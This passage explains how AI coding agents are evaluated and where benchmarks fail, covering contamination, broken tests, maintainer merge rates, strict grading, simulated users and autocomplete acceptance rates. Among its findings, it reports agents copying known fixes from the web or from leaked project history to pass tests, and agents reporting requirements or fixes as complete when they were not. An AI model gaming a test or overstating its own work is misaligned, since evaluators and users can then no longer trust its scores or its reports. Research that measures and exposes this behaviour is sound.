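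Another approach is to keep every task but disguise it. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*. They reworded the issues, renamed files and functions throughout each project (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered the code, and rewrote the part near the bug without fixing the bug. Pass@1 on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 points across four models. The same changes did not lower pass@1 on tasks newer than the models, although the agents needed more steps, so the disguise doesn't seem to make tasks much harder in itself.

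The points lost on the disguised tasks reflect both memory of particular fixes and general familiarity with projects such as Django. That familiarity helps someone who works on Django but not the developer at the online shop, whose code has never been public, so the score on the disguised tasks is the better guide for her.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a leak. *Cross-Context Verification* also cites a finding that, for 32.67% of successful patches, the issue text or comments contained the solution. Brand and Denain reply that real bug reports often suggest a fix, and that many projects ask for one. Raghavendra and colleagues note that Anthropic screens SWE-bench tasks for signs of memorisation and excludes suspect ones from its headline scores. This is sensible, but it means that two companies' scores may cover different tasks.

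### Looking up the answer during the test

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale AI, the data company that built SWE-Bench Pro, took its public tasks from projects with licences such as the GPL, which it expected would deter companies from training on them. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version of the software to share its code. When OpenAI questioned models about the tasks, it found fewer and milder signs of contamination than with Verified, and no model could recite a complete fix.

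An agent with internet access, however, can look up the fix instead of remembering it. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain used a model to review 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro. The reviewing model classed 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix. In most of these runs, the agent found the merged pull request or the corrected file on the web. In others, it searched the project's history, which the test environment included by mistake, for the later commit that fixed the bug. With the history and most of the web blocked, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score of Composer 2.5, made by Jain's company, Cursor, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than a point.

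Opus 4.8 could evidently have solved many of these tasks unaided. About 400 of its passes used retrieved fixes, but blocking the sources reduced its passes by only about 100. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) also report that a leading model passed 351 tasks with solutions copied from GitHub and still passed 237 of them once GitHub was blocked. Access to the answers inflated the scores, but by much less than the number of copied fixes.

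### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When SWE-Bench Pro came out, GPT-5 led with 23.3%, while most top models scored above 70% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro*. Eight months later, the best score was 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the benchmark, as described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026). An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Agents investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. This review put the number of broken tasks at 200, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and put the number at 249, or 34.1%.

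OpenAI sorted the faults into four types. The table illustrates the first two with the pylint and sympy tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The third example is a SWE-Bench Pro task that Dan and colleagues describe, and the fourth comes from OpenAI's audit.

| Fault | Example | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | The tests import a function whose name the issue never mentions | Correct code fails |
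| Underspecified prompt | The tests cover three issues, but the prompt describes one | Correct code fails |
| Low-coverage tests | The tests check only how a new cache (a store of recent results) handles errors, so a cache that stores nothing passes | Wrong code passes |
| Misleading prompt | The prompt shows one space at the start of a line, and the tests require two | Correct code fails |

The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests. Engineers judged these to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. OpenAI attributes the faults to the tasks' origin: people wrote the issues and tests to collaborate with one another, often over long discussions, and the tests had to check one particular change, not every possible solution. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

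### Reading a score of 80% when 30% of the tasks are broken

Suppose 30% of a benchmark's tasks are broken and an agent scores 80%. Let x be its pass rate on the sound tasks and y its pass rate on the broken ones. Then 0.7x + 0.3y = 0.8, so x = (0.8 − 0.3y)/0.7.

| Pass rate on broken tasks (y) | Pass rate on sound tasks (x) |
|---|---|
| 33% | 100% |
| 50% | 93% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 71% |

A score of 80% could therefore come from an agent that solves every sound task or from one that fails more than a quarter of them. If the faults mostly make correct code fail, the agent's pass rate is lower on broken tasks than on sound ones, and the score understates its ability. If weak tests or leaked answers let the agent pass the broken tasks, the score overstates its ability. Leaked answers to sound tasks would inflate the pass rate on those tasks too.

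If the broken tasks had all been impossible, no agent could have scored more than 70%, yet the model scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. That is about 587 passes, and the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model passed at least 105 broken ones. Low test coverage was the main fault in about 69 tasks. Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault should have made them harder to pass. The score alone doesn't show whether the model guessed unstated requirements, remembered the fixes or looked them up, or whether the engineers judged some tasks too harshly.

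Comparisons between agents also depend on how often each one passes the broken tasks. Suppose a second agent scores 76%, 4 points below the first. If both pass the broken tasks equally often, the first agent leads by 5.7 points on the sound tasks. If the first agent's pass rate on the broken tasks is more than 13 points higher than the second's, the second agent is better on the sound ones.

Dan and colleagues, from Scale AI and the AI company Reflection AI, have since repaired the benchmark. They discarded 89 tasks and repaired 391 others. Together these are 66% of the original set, but the figure isn't comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because many of the repairs only tidied the way the tests run. When they changed an instruction after engineers had confirmed a fault, a second engineer who hadn't seen the original task or its solution had to solve it from the new text alone. On the 642 remaining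 tasks, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's harness scores 99.4%. They examined 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every system had previously failed 18 of these, and all the leading systems now solve 15 of those 18, so the earlier failures were evidently the benchmark's fault. The new score may still partly reflect memorization, since the code fixes were public before the models existed.

### A narrow sample of programming

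Even with perfect tests and no leaks, a benchmark would measure only the kind of work it contains. Nearly half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from Django, and five of its 12 projects supply over 80%. Half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. Brand and Denain report that 87% of the tasks are bug fixes, 9% are new features and 4% restructure existing code. The annotators expected 39% of the tasks to take an experienced engineer less than 15 minutes and another 52% less than an hour. These estimates may be optimistic, as engineers who tried four of the tasks rated at less than 15 minutes needed between 8 and 84 minutes.

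SWE-bench Verified draws its tasks from merged pull requests with tests, which favours small, isolated bugs, and its annotators removed issues with unclear descriptions. A high score is therefore good evidence that an agent can fix a small, well-described bug in a popular Python project, but much weaker evidence that it can design a new feature, work from a vague request or change a private system in another language. SWE-Bench Pro has larger changes and includes code in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript, but its public tasks come from only 11 projects. Neither benchmark tests whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch.

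### What a flawed benchmark can still show

Large differences between models usually remain after these faults are corrected. GPT-4 led HumanEval by 15 points before EvalPlus added its tests and by 9 points afterwards. The models that changed places had similar scores to begin with. ChatGPT and two open models started within two points of one another, and both open models finished ahead of ChatGPT. On SWE-bench Verified, the corrections in *UTBoost* changed 11 of 45 rankings, on a leaderboard where 0.8 points had separated first place from second.

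The argument assumes that the faults affect all models about equally, but leaked answers often affect some more than others. On SWE-bench Multilingual, a related benchmark that covers several programming languages, Jain found Composer 2.5 ahead of Opus 4.6 by 79.2% to 76.3% under standard conditions. When the project history and most of the web were blocked, Opus 4.6 led by 76.1% to 71.6%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro in its index of coding agents in June 2026, partly because agents could copy solutions from the project history. After the change, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73, so a buyer using the index might have chosen differently between the two.

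Finding the faults is also getting cheaper. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that used language models to audit 50 complex biology tasks for less than $15 and found 83.3% of the problems that experts had identified. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditing agent that checked 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks in many fields. The agent flagged major faults in 25.7% of all tasks and 14.1% of the coding tasks. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9% and changed some rankings.

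These automated audits produce false alarms. When people checked 56 of the major faults that Wang and colleagues' agent had reported across 12 benchmarks, they fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. Engineers repairing SWE-Bench Pro rejected the automated findings on 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. Human checking now accounts for most of the cost. The 23 engineers spent 404 hours on those 200 tasks, or about two hours per task, while the automated audit of the biology tasks cost about 30 cents per task.

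## Why code that passes its tests may still be unusable

Repairing a benchmark's tests makes its scores more accurate, but a pass still means only that the code did what the tests check. Maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a software project, also care whether the code is readable, fits the rest of the project, and causes problems the tests don't cover. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how often maintainers would merge AI-written patches that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected roughly half, even after METR adjusted for the many human-written patches they also reject.

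### What happened when maintainers reviewed the patches

METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects. Two maintain the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one maintains the documentation generator Sphinx, and one maintains the testing tool pytest. These projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from existing runs of five models, the oldest an early Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR uploaded the patches to private GitHub copies of the projects, each restored to its state at the time of the issue, and asked the maintainers to review them as they would any other pull request.

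They reviewed 296 AI patches and 47 of the human reference patches. They knew people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. They accepted each patch or requested changes, gave the main reason for any rejection, and estimated how close the patch was to being mergeable.

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. To check this assumption, it had them review 31 failed patches covering 27 issues, and they found valid work on only one issue. OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's hardest tasks suggests that overly strict tests are more common than METR's check found, so the maintainers' scores may be slightly too low. METR's results barely changed when it corrected for the error rate it had found.

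The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had already merged all of them. They rated those patches as about 90% finished on average, so the disagreement was probably largely about details on which reviewers differ. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, a model with a 34% merge rate gets an adjusted score of 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

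On this scale, the models' test scores were on average 24.2 points higher than their maintainer scores (standard error 2.7 points), compared with 34.9 points without the adjustment. The two gaps imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have merged about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment. The raw figure better reflects what happens at a first review, while the adjusted one compares the agents' code with code that was good enough for the project. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest. It was about as large when METR counted any patch the maintainers rated more than 80% finished as a success.

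METR measured the same gap in terms of task length. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an even chance of success on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes when judged by the tests, but only about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. Both numbers are rough because the benchmark's tasks don't vary much in length.

### Why they said no

The maintainers sorted their reasons for rejecting patches into three main groups. Some patches didn't resolve the issue or had bugs, some broke other code, and some worked but were badly written, for example because they were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions. Better tests could catch most problems in the first two groups, but no practical test would catch those in the third.

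The mix of faults differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more of its passing patches to be functionally wrong. Maintainers accepted few more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from 3.7 Sonnet, although many that would once have failed the tests now had only stylistic faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mainly improved code quality. GPT-5's code quality was considerably worse than that of the Claude models, which its test score didn't reflect.

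METR found only weak evidence, based on five models, that models are learning to pass tests faster than they are learning to write code that maintainers want. Test scores rose faster than maintainers' scores by 9.6 points a year, but the standard error was 5.5 points. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, the maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

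The reviews also differed from real ones. The old copies of the projects couldn't run continuous integration, the automated checks that normally accompany a pull request, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. It also asked them to ignore missing tests, which favoured the agents. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human patches because those were already in their projects.

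The most important difference is that the agents had one attempt and no feedback. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of revising their patches as human contributors do, and it expects better instructions to remove many of the faults. The newest model it tested is also several generations old by the end of 2026. The gap between test scores and merge rates may well have grown or shrunk since, but the two measure different things whichever model wrote the patch.

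The tasks were also small, with human patches in the sample changing about 17 lines on average. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an earlier and much smaller study, the average was over 500. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of those issues, but when METR staff reviewed some of its pull requests, they found none that a project could merge as it stood.

A study like this takes a lot of maintainers' time, so it is hard to repeat for every new model. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes one way around this. More than 20 open-source maintainers helped build 150 tasks, with about 40 hours of work on each, and listed in advance what they would object to in a review. A patch passes only if it has no "blockers", meaning problems that would stop a maintainer from merging it. Cognition, which sells coding agents, reports 81% fewer false passes than on SWE-Bench Pro.

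### Passing most checks and finishing the job

Scores can be far lower when a patch must pass every check than when its results on the same checks are averaged. Suppose a job has ten requirements and an agent meets each 90% of the time. Its average score is 90%. If the failures are independent, the chance that it meets all ten is 0.9^10, or about 35%. To finish the whole job 90% of the time, it would have to meet each requirement about 99% of the time.

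Real failures are seldom independent. Suppose each job has ten requirements and an agent meets 90% of them on average. If it misinterprets one job in ten and meets none of that job's requirements, but meets all ten on every other job, it finishes 90% of jobs. If it misses exactly one requirement on every job, a different one each time, it finishes none. The average alone therefore doesn't show how much of the work is ready to use.

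In *Stripe evals*, published by the payments company Stripe, Prasad, Mak and Kurse (2026) tested 14 pairs of model and harness on 69 jobs that a business might give a developer, such as building a checkout page, charging per seat for a subscription or splitting a payment between sellers in a marketplace. They ran every job with and without a Stripe plugin that supplies current guidance. Across all runs, the average score was 78.1%, but only 29.4% of runs met every necessary criterion. If a job had five independent criteria and each was met 78.1% of the time, all five would be met in about 29% of runs.

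Payments show why the stricter figure matters. The online shop can't launch a new checkout that takes money correctly but does nothing when a card payment fails, however many other criteria it meets. Agents also tended to use old versions of Stripe's interface, because those are more common in their training data. The plugin reduced the share of outdated parameters in the agents' calls from 7% to 1.3%. Stripe has an interest in showing that its plugin works, but no obvious reason to make the agents' strict scores look bad.

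The two measures can also rank agents differently. With the plugin, Claude Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher average than Claude Fable 5.2 (86.2% against 85.2%), but Fable 5.2 met every necessary criterion in more of its runs (43.2% against 36.0%). The difference in runs that met every criterion is about ten out of nearly 140 per agent, so it may be due to chance.

The gap is wider still on large programming jobs. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) describes 101 assignments, each in a different open-source project. The agent joins a simulated software company and must ask 26 colleagues and search the company's records to find out what to build. It starts with a note of about 200 words and has eight hours, according to *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German trade article on the benchmark. The average reference solution adds nearly 3,000 lines of code, about 90 times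 as many as the average SWE-bench fix changes. An assignment counts as complete only if all the hidden tests pass.

| Agent | Average score or target tests passed | Jobs meeting every requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent checks at 90% | 90% | 35% |
| *Stripe evals*, all runs | 78.1% | 29.4% |
| *Stripe evals*, GPT-6 Astra with plugin | 90.0% | 52.9% |
| *SWE-CoWork*, GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 7.9% |
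| *SWE-CoWork*, Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 6.9% |
| *SWE-CoWork*, best other model | 39.1% | 1.0% |

Poor communication seems the most likely reason that code can pass its tests and still be unusable. Opus 5.5 usually sent its first question to the right colleague, but it obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. Cornelißen reports that in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait, it never followed up. DeepSeek V4 Pro typically sent no messages.

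But communication can't be the whole explanation. Xuan also gave two models the complete requirements at the start, and GPT-6 Astra then passed almost 79% of the target tests, 16 percentage points more than before. Yet it completed 8 of the 101 assignments, the same number as before. In the runs by Opus 5.5, more than half of the failed tests that Xuan could trace to a requirement involved one that the agent already knew about but had implemented wrongly or not at all.

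An all-or-nothing score also magnifies faults in the benchmark. Suppose every assignment has 50 tests and 1% of all tests are impossible to pass. An average score loses only one percentage point, but about 40% of the assignments (1 − 0.99^50) contain at least one impossible test, so no agent could complete them. A completion rate below 8% may therefore reflect some bad tests as well as unfinished work.

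A model can still score well under strict grading. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) tested 18 models on 56 simulated days of office work and counted a day as solved only if the agent met all its responsibilities and did nothing forbidden. Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the days, while 13 of the models solved fewer than 20%. The work wasn't programming, but the results show that a very good agent can meet a long list of requirements, and that models can differ much more on this measure than on an average.

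### Working code that nobody needed

A user of a charity app asked a coding agent to let people split a donation between several organisations. Claude Opus 5.5 built a new screen and new database tables, and tested them with 267 tests and four browser tests, all of which passed. But the app could already split donations, and Opus had come across the code for it, so the project now had two systems for the same job. A good engineer would have pointed to the existing feature and asked what else the user needed.

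*sudo L7* (Heiner, Alrifai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark from the data company Surge AI. "L7" is a grade for staff engineers, who are senior engineers paid largely for their judgment. Such engineers wrote the 60 tasks, 38 of which are set in private commercial code. The requests are deliberately vague, as real ones often are, and ten rest on a false premise that the agent should notice. Another task asks the agent to correct a typing error in a configuration file. The correction is trivial, but applying it could replace the load balancer, which distributes a site's visitors among its servers, and the agent should say so first.

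Each task has a hidden list of criteria, with 1,287 across all tasks. An attempt passes only if it meets all the criteria the engineers marked as most serious. There are 374 of these, about six per task, and 54% concern something other than whether the code works, such as whether the agent checked dangerous cases or reported its work truthfully. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, passing 52.2% of attempts. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 33.9%, and 13 of the 19 models passed less than 19%. A model that met each of six independent criteria 90% of the time would pass about 53% of attempts, so Fable 5.2's score is compatible with good work on most individual criteria.

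The score probably understates how often these agents succeed on ordinary work, because every task was built around a leading model's failure. Agents also couldn't get answers during an attempt, so they could raise questions only in their final reports. With 60 tasks, differences of a few points mean little, but Fable 5.2's 20-point lead over Fable 5.1 is well outside the margin of error.

A language model grades the agent's work by reading the record of what it did, running the code, and using the test results as evidence. Heiner and colleagues compared three other models with software engineers and found that each agreed with an engineer on 85 to 86% of criteria, about as often as a second engineer did. This is encouraging but not decisive, because the model that does the grading wasn't one of the three. The engineers also saw the models' verdict before giving their own whenever all three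 models agreed, which could have raised the agreement.

An 85% rate of agreement also matters more when one missed criterion is enough to fail an attempt. If disagreements were independent, two engineers would give the same verdict on all six serious criteria only about 38% of the time. They would agree more often on whether the attempt passed, since they could fail it for different reasons, but some of the failures on the leaderboard must be debatable.

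### Requirements that appear while the work is under way

Apart from SWE-CoWork and Stripe's scenarios, all the coding evaluations so far give the agent a single request and let it work alone. Developers rarely work that way. Even a careful developer at the online shop might ask for free delivery on orders of exactly 50 euros and not remember until she reads the first patch that gift cards shouldn't count towards the total.

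*SWE-INTERACT* (2026) turns existing benchmark tasks into conversations of this kind. A second language model plays the user, with a written personality and a goal. It starts with an incomplete request, comments on the agent's plan, inspects the files with its own tools, and reveals more requirements as it responds to the work. The task can be the same as in an ordinary benchmark, but the agent has to discover part of it.

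*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) turned 109 of 11,260 recorded sessions between developers and coding agents into repeatable tasks. A language model plays the user, because a different agent makes different mistakes, and the original user's complaints about bugs it never wrote would confuse it. After each turn by the agent, the model receives a summary of the latest work and chooses one of five actions: stay silent (the default), ask a question, redirect the agent, add a requirement, or tell it to look at something outside the project. The model also has notes from the recorded session on what the real user wanted and what led them to speak up.

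*SWE-Together* then scores the finished code against a fixed list of goals, with partial credit, and separately counts how often the simulated user had to correct the agent. No test of the final code can measure those corrections. Two agents may finish with equally good patches, but one that needed six rounds of complaints is less useful to a developer than one that needed a single request. Wu and colleagues found that stronger agents generally produced better code with fewer corrections, which gives some support to ordinary rankings, at least when the differences between agents are large.

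The 109 tasks are less than 1% of the recorded sessions and weren't chosen at random. Wu and colleagues dropped sessions that depended on a live service or private passwords, and sessions in which the human had written most of the final change. These choices are sensible for a repeatable test, but they remove much of the work in which people and agents collaborate most closely.

Coding agents can also break code that already worked. *SWE-DIVE* (2026) used simulated users with different personalities and found that this happened more often when users changed their requirements or left them open. It covered only 11 tasks, so the finding is preliminary.

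Users also change the project's code themselves. *SWE-Touch* examined sessions from *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real exchanges with coding agents, and found such changes in 59% of them. To test how agents handle these changes, the benchmark inserts a small, plausible edit that conflicts with the agent's bug fix while the agent is working on it, along with a message from the user. In the delivery example, the developer might "tidy up" the comparison just as the agent reaches it and put the original `>` back.

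Across nine models, these edits lowered the average score on SWE-bench Verified by 7.7 points. Some open models lost up to 16.5 points, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 lost little, so the ranking changed. In 63.3% of the failed runs, the agent left the user's conflicting code in place. The edits themselves caused the drop, and the accompanying messages had little effect.

*SWE-Touch* uses only edits that prevent success and places them where they will do harm, whereas most of the changes in real sessions were presumably helpful or at least harmless. The 7.7 points therefore don't estimate how much everyday collaboration lowers an agent's score. It is also not obvious that an agent should overwrite something its user has just typed, since a good colleague would ask first. The experiment does show that several agents with good scores didn't notice that the code had changed, or didn't check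 the consequences.

### Whether a simulated user is close enough to a person

A language model playing a colleague may be more patient than a real colleague, answer more fully, or misunderstand in different ways. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which changing the simulator alone changed the agents' scores. Agents also share writing habits with the models that play their users, which could make the conversation easier than one with a tired developer who types in fragments.

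Researchers can limit the problem. *SWE-Together* ties the simulated user to a real person's recorded aims and measures how completely it conveyed them. This would reveal if one agent had an easier job because its simulated user left out half the requirements. Barres and colleagues discard any run in which the scripted events didn't happen as planned. They also had 54 professionals do the same simulated workdays as the agents, which shows how people cope with the same colleagues, although those colleagues are still simulated. The average agent did better than the professionals in everything except discretion, where they were about equal. The tasks were office work with little technical difficulty, so the comparison may not apply to programming.

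The objection applies to the 64% figure for requirements obtained in SWE-CoWork, since real colleagues might have volunteered more or less than the simulated ones did. It hardly applies to the low completion rate, because GPT-6 Astra completed no more assignments when it received every requirement in writing. It also explains little of the drop in *SWE-Touch*, which came from the changed code.

Researchers can avoid the problem with simulated users by observing real developers. For *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), they observed 19 open-source developers using agents on open issues the developers chose. But nobody could repeat such a study for every new model, and developers who worked on the same issue again with another model would already know more about it. Simulated users are most useful for comparing agents under equal conditions, and much less reliable for predicting how many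 corrections a particular team will have to make.

### What an unfinished patch is worth

The strongest objection to all-or-nothing grading is that developers keep some of the code that falls short. A patch that meets nine of ten requirements scores zero under a strict rule, but it may need only a few more minutes of work. Measuring how much programmers gain from imperfect code takes experiments with programmers, but arithmetic is enough to work out when a gain is possible.

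In the earlier example, the delivery bug took 30 minutes to fix by hand, while requesting and checking the agent's patch took 13, so the developer saves time if she can repair a faulty patch in less than 17 minutes. If the agent has only ignored the project's naming conventions, the repair might take 5 minutes, and she saves 12. If it has misunderstood the problem and she starts again from nothing, she loses the 13 minutes she spent on the request and the checking. METR's maintainers would reject both patches, so the reason for a rejection matters as much as the rejection. A shift from wrong behaviour to poor style, such as METR saw between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, can therefore be real progress even if the merge rate barely changes.

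How much time a coding assistant saves depends partly on whether its user can tell what is missing. In SWE-CoWork, Opus 5.5 reported 826 requirements as complete, but 255 of them failed their hidden tests, according to Cornelißen. The other 69% passed, but nothing in the reports distinguished them from the failures, so a team without the hidden tests would have had to check all 826. An agent that completed fewer requirements but correctly reported which ones were complete might save the team more time.

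One task in *sudo L7* asked agents to make the fraud labels in a set of training data trustworthy. Opus 5.5 repaired more of the problems than Sonnet 5.5 did, but it opened its report by saying it had fixed the labelling while known faults remained, and it failed. Sonnet 5.5 fixed one real bug, added checks to expose the remaining problems, and stated what it couldn't fix without the actual data, so the next person knew where to start.

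## What acceptance rates in the editor measure

Nearly all the results so far come from tasks that researchers set. The maker of an autocomplete tool can also record what developers do with its suggestions in their own work. These records are plentiful and easy to collect. Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, handles more than 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain. The usual summary of such records is the acceptance rate.

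### From a pause in typing to code that stays

Suppose the developer at the online shop pauses while fixing the delivery bug. The plugin in her editor detects a good moment for a suggestion, logs an opportunity and sends a request to the model, which generates a line of code. A filter may then discard the line, for example because it wouldn't compile. If she has already typed something else, the line no longer fits and never appears. Otherwise the editor displays it, and the log records it as shown. She presses Tab to accept it. Over the next few minutes, the plugin checks whether she has edited or deleted the accepted text.

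*Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* (de Moor, Hrynevich and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, a maker of code editors, 31% of the suggestions that the cloud model generates reach the screen. Developers accept 31% of those, or just under 10% of everything generated.

*Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion* (Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2022) reports counts for 2,047 GitHub Copilot users over four weeks. The average user had 13,085 opportunities for a suggestion, saw 1,872 suggestions and accepted 504, which contained 25,870 characters. The acceptance rate is therefore about 27% if the denominator is suggestions shown, but about 4% if it is opportunities. Ten minutes after acceptance, 241 of the 504 were unchanged and 382 were mostly unchanged, with less than a third of the text altered.

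| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | accepted ÷ shown | 27% |
| Acceptances per opportunity | accepted ÷ opportunities | 4% |
| Acceptances per hour of active use | accepted ÷ 77 hours | 6.5 |
| Accepted characters per hour of active use | characters ÷ 77 hours | 336 |
| Retention, strict | unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ accepted | 48% |
| Retention, lenient | mostly unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ accepted | 76% |
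| Unchanged suggestions per suggestion shown | unchanged after 10 minutes ÷ shown | 13% |

Some companies also report completions per user, the number of suggestions a person accepts in a day. This depends on how much the person programs as well as on the tool. The 27% acceptance rate pools all users' suggestions, so heavy users count for more. Averaging the users' individual rates instead gives 26%, and the median user accepted 24%.

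### How closely acceptance follows a sense of productivity

Ziegler and colleagues wanted to know which of these measures best reflects how productive developers feel. GitHub emailed 17,420 users of a free preview of Copilot and matched 2,047 replies to usage records. Respondents rated their agreement with 12 statements, such as "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot", on a five-point scale. Each person's productivity score was the average of their answers.

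Acceptance rate had the highest correlation with this score, at 0.24. This is a weak relationship, in which differences in acceptance rate account for about 6% of the variation in scores (0.24 squared). The correlation was 0.21 for acceptances per hour, 0.16 for accepted characters per hour, and zero for strict retention after ten minutes.

The result for retention surprised Ziegler and colleagues, who propose that a suggestion can be useful as a template that the developer then changes. It probably also matters that retention is measured per accepted suggestion. A developer who accepts one suggestion a day and keeps it has perfect retention but gets little help. Dividing the same unchanged suggestions by the number shown raises the correlation from zero to 0.17. Counting suggestions that were mostly unchanged after 30 seconds, again per suggestion shown, raises it to 0.23, practically the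 same as for acceptance rate. The study therefore doesn't show that code survival is irrelevant.

A correlation between acceptance rates and self-rated productivity doesn't show that accepting more suggestions makes anyone more productive. People who like a tool may both accept more suggestions and rate themselves higher, and they can feel productive without finishing sooner. Ziegler and colleagues note that a developer whose faulty Tab key accepted 80% of suggestions by accident would gain nothing from the high acceptance rate.

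The acceptance rate can also change while the tool stays the same. American users accepted 21.2% of suggestions during working hours and 23.5% at weekends. Most of this difference arose because different people were programming at weekends, since individuals accepted fewer suggestions than usual when they worked outside their normal hours. Ziegler and colleagues recommend acceptance rate for judging small changes to a model, but not for comparing tools that present their suggestions differently.

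### Similar rates, very different amounts of code

Other companies soon published figures for their internal tools. *ML-Enhanced Code Completion Improves Developer Productivity* (Tabachnyk and Nikolov, 2022) reported acceptance rates at Google of 25% for single-line suggestions and 34% for longer ones. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (Murali, Maddila and colleagues, 2024) reported that 16,000 developers at Meta accepted 22% of 4.5 million suggestions in 2023. Both companies counted only suggestions that stayed on screen for about three quarters of a second, so that developers had time to read them. The Copilot study had no such rule, which makes its 27% hard to compare with theirs.

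More recent rates are only a little higher. *Multi-line AI-assisted Code Authoring* (Dunay, Thakkar and colleagues, 2024) reports 29% at Meta, *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (2025) reports 38% at Google, and the JetBrains figure from January 2026 is 31%. Models improved a great deal over this period, but the rate changed little, probably in part because companies used better models to offer longer and more ambitious suggestions, which are harder to get right.

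The share of Google's new code that came from accepted suggestions changed much more, rising from about 3% in 2022 to 67% in 2025, although the two figures may not use exactly the same definition. Within a single company, too, the acceptance rate is a poor guide to how much code a tool contributes. Meta's developers accepted 22% of suggestions in Python and 17% in Rust, but the tool wrote 8% of the Python code and 9% of the Rust code. When Meta added multi-line suggestions, developers accepted them at the same 29% rate as single-line ones, but multi-line suggestions made up 16% of the suggestions shown and 42% of the accepted characters.

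Google and Meta define even the share of code differently. Google divides accepted characters by the sum of accepted and typed characters. Meta divides accepted characters by typed characters alone and calls the result "keystrokes saved". This figure rose from 9% to 17% with the multi-line suggestions and a new model. Google's 67% would be about 200% by Meta's formula, and Meta's 17% would be about 15% by Google's. Neither formula subtracts text that the developer later deletes.

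Ansible Lightspeed suggests code for automating the management of computer systems. Sahoo, Pujar and colleagues (2024) found in *Insights from the Usage of the Ansible Lightspeed Code Completion Service* that its users accepted 65.9% of suggestions, about twice the usual rate. This may be partly because the tool suggests code only after the user has described the task in writing. The figure also covers only the 3,910 people who came back after their first day, out of 10,696 who tried the tool.

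These users then deleted 18% of what they had accepted. Sahoo and colleagues calculated a "strong acceptance rate" of 49.1%, which excludes suggestions that users deleted, changed by half or more, or altered in a critical part. This stricter rule also produces errors, such as 346 suggestions counted as rejected when the user had only shortened the name of a module (a ready-made component) to an equally valid form.

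An edit also doesn't show what was wrong with a suggestion. In an experiment with 27 students, Tan, Long and colleagues found that participants changed suggested code mainly because the output format was wrong, the logic was flawed or the style was inconsistent (*How far are AI-powered programming assistants from meeting developers' needs?*, 2024). A wrong format may take seconds to fix, while flawed logic can take much longer.

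### A higher rate with less code left

Suppose the shop's developer uses two autocomplete tools, X and Y, for equal amounts of similar work.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions shown | 100 | 40 |
| Suggestions accepted | 30 | 18 |
| Acceptance rate | 30% | 45% |
| Characters per accepted suggestion | 20 | 25 |
| Accepted characters | 600 | 450 |
| Share of accepted text kept | 60% | 70% |
| Characters kept | 360 | 315 |
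| Suggestions not accepted | 70 | 22 |

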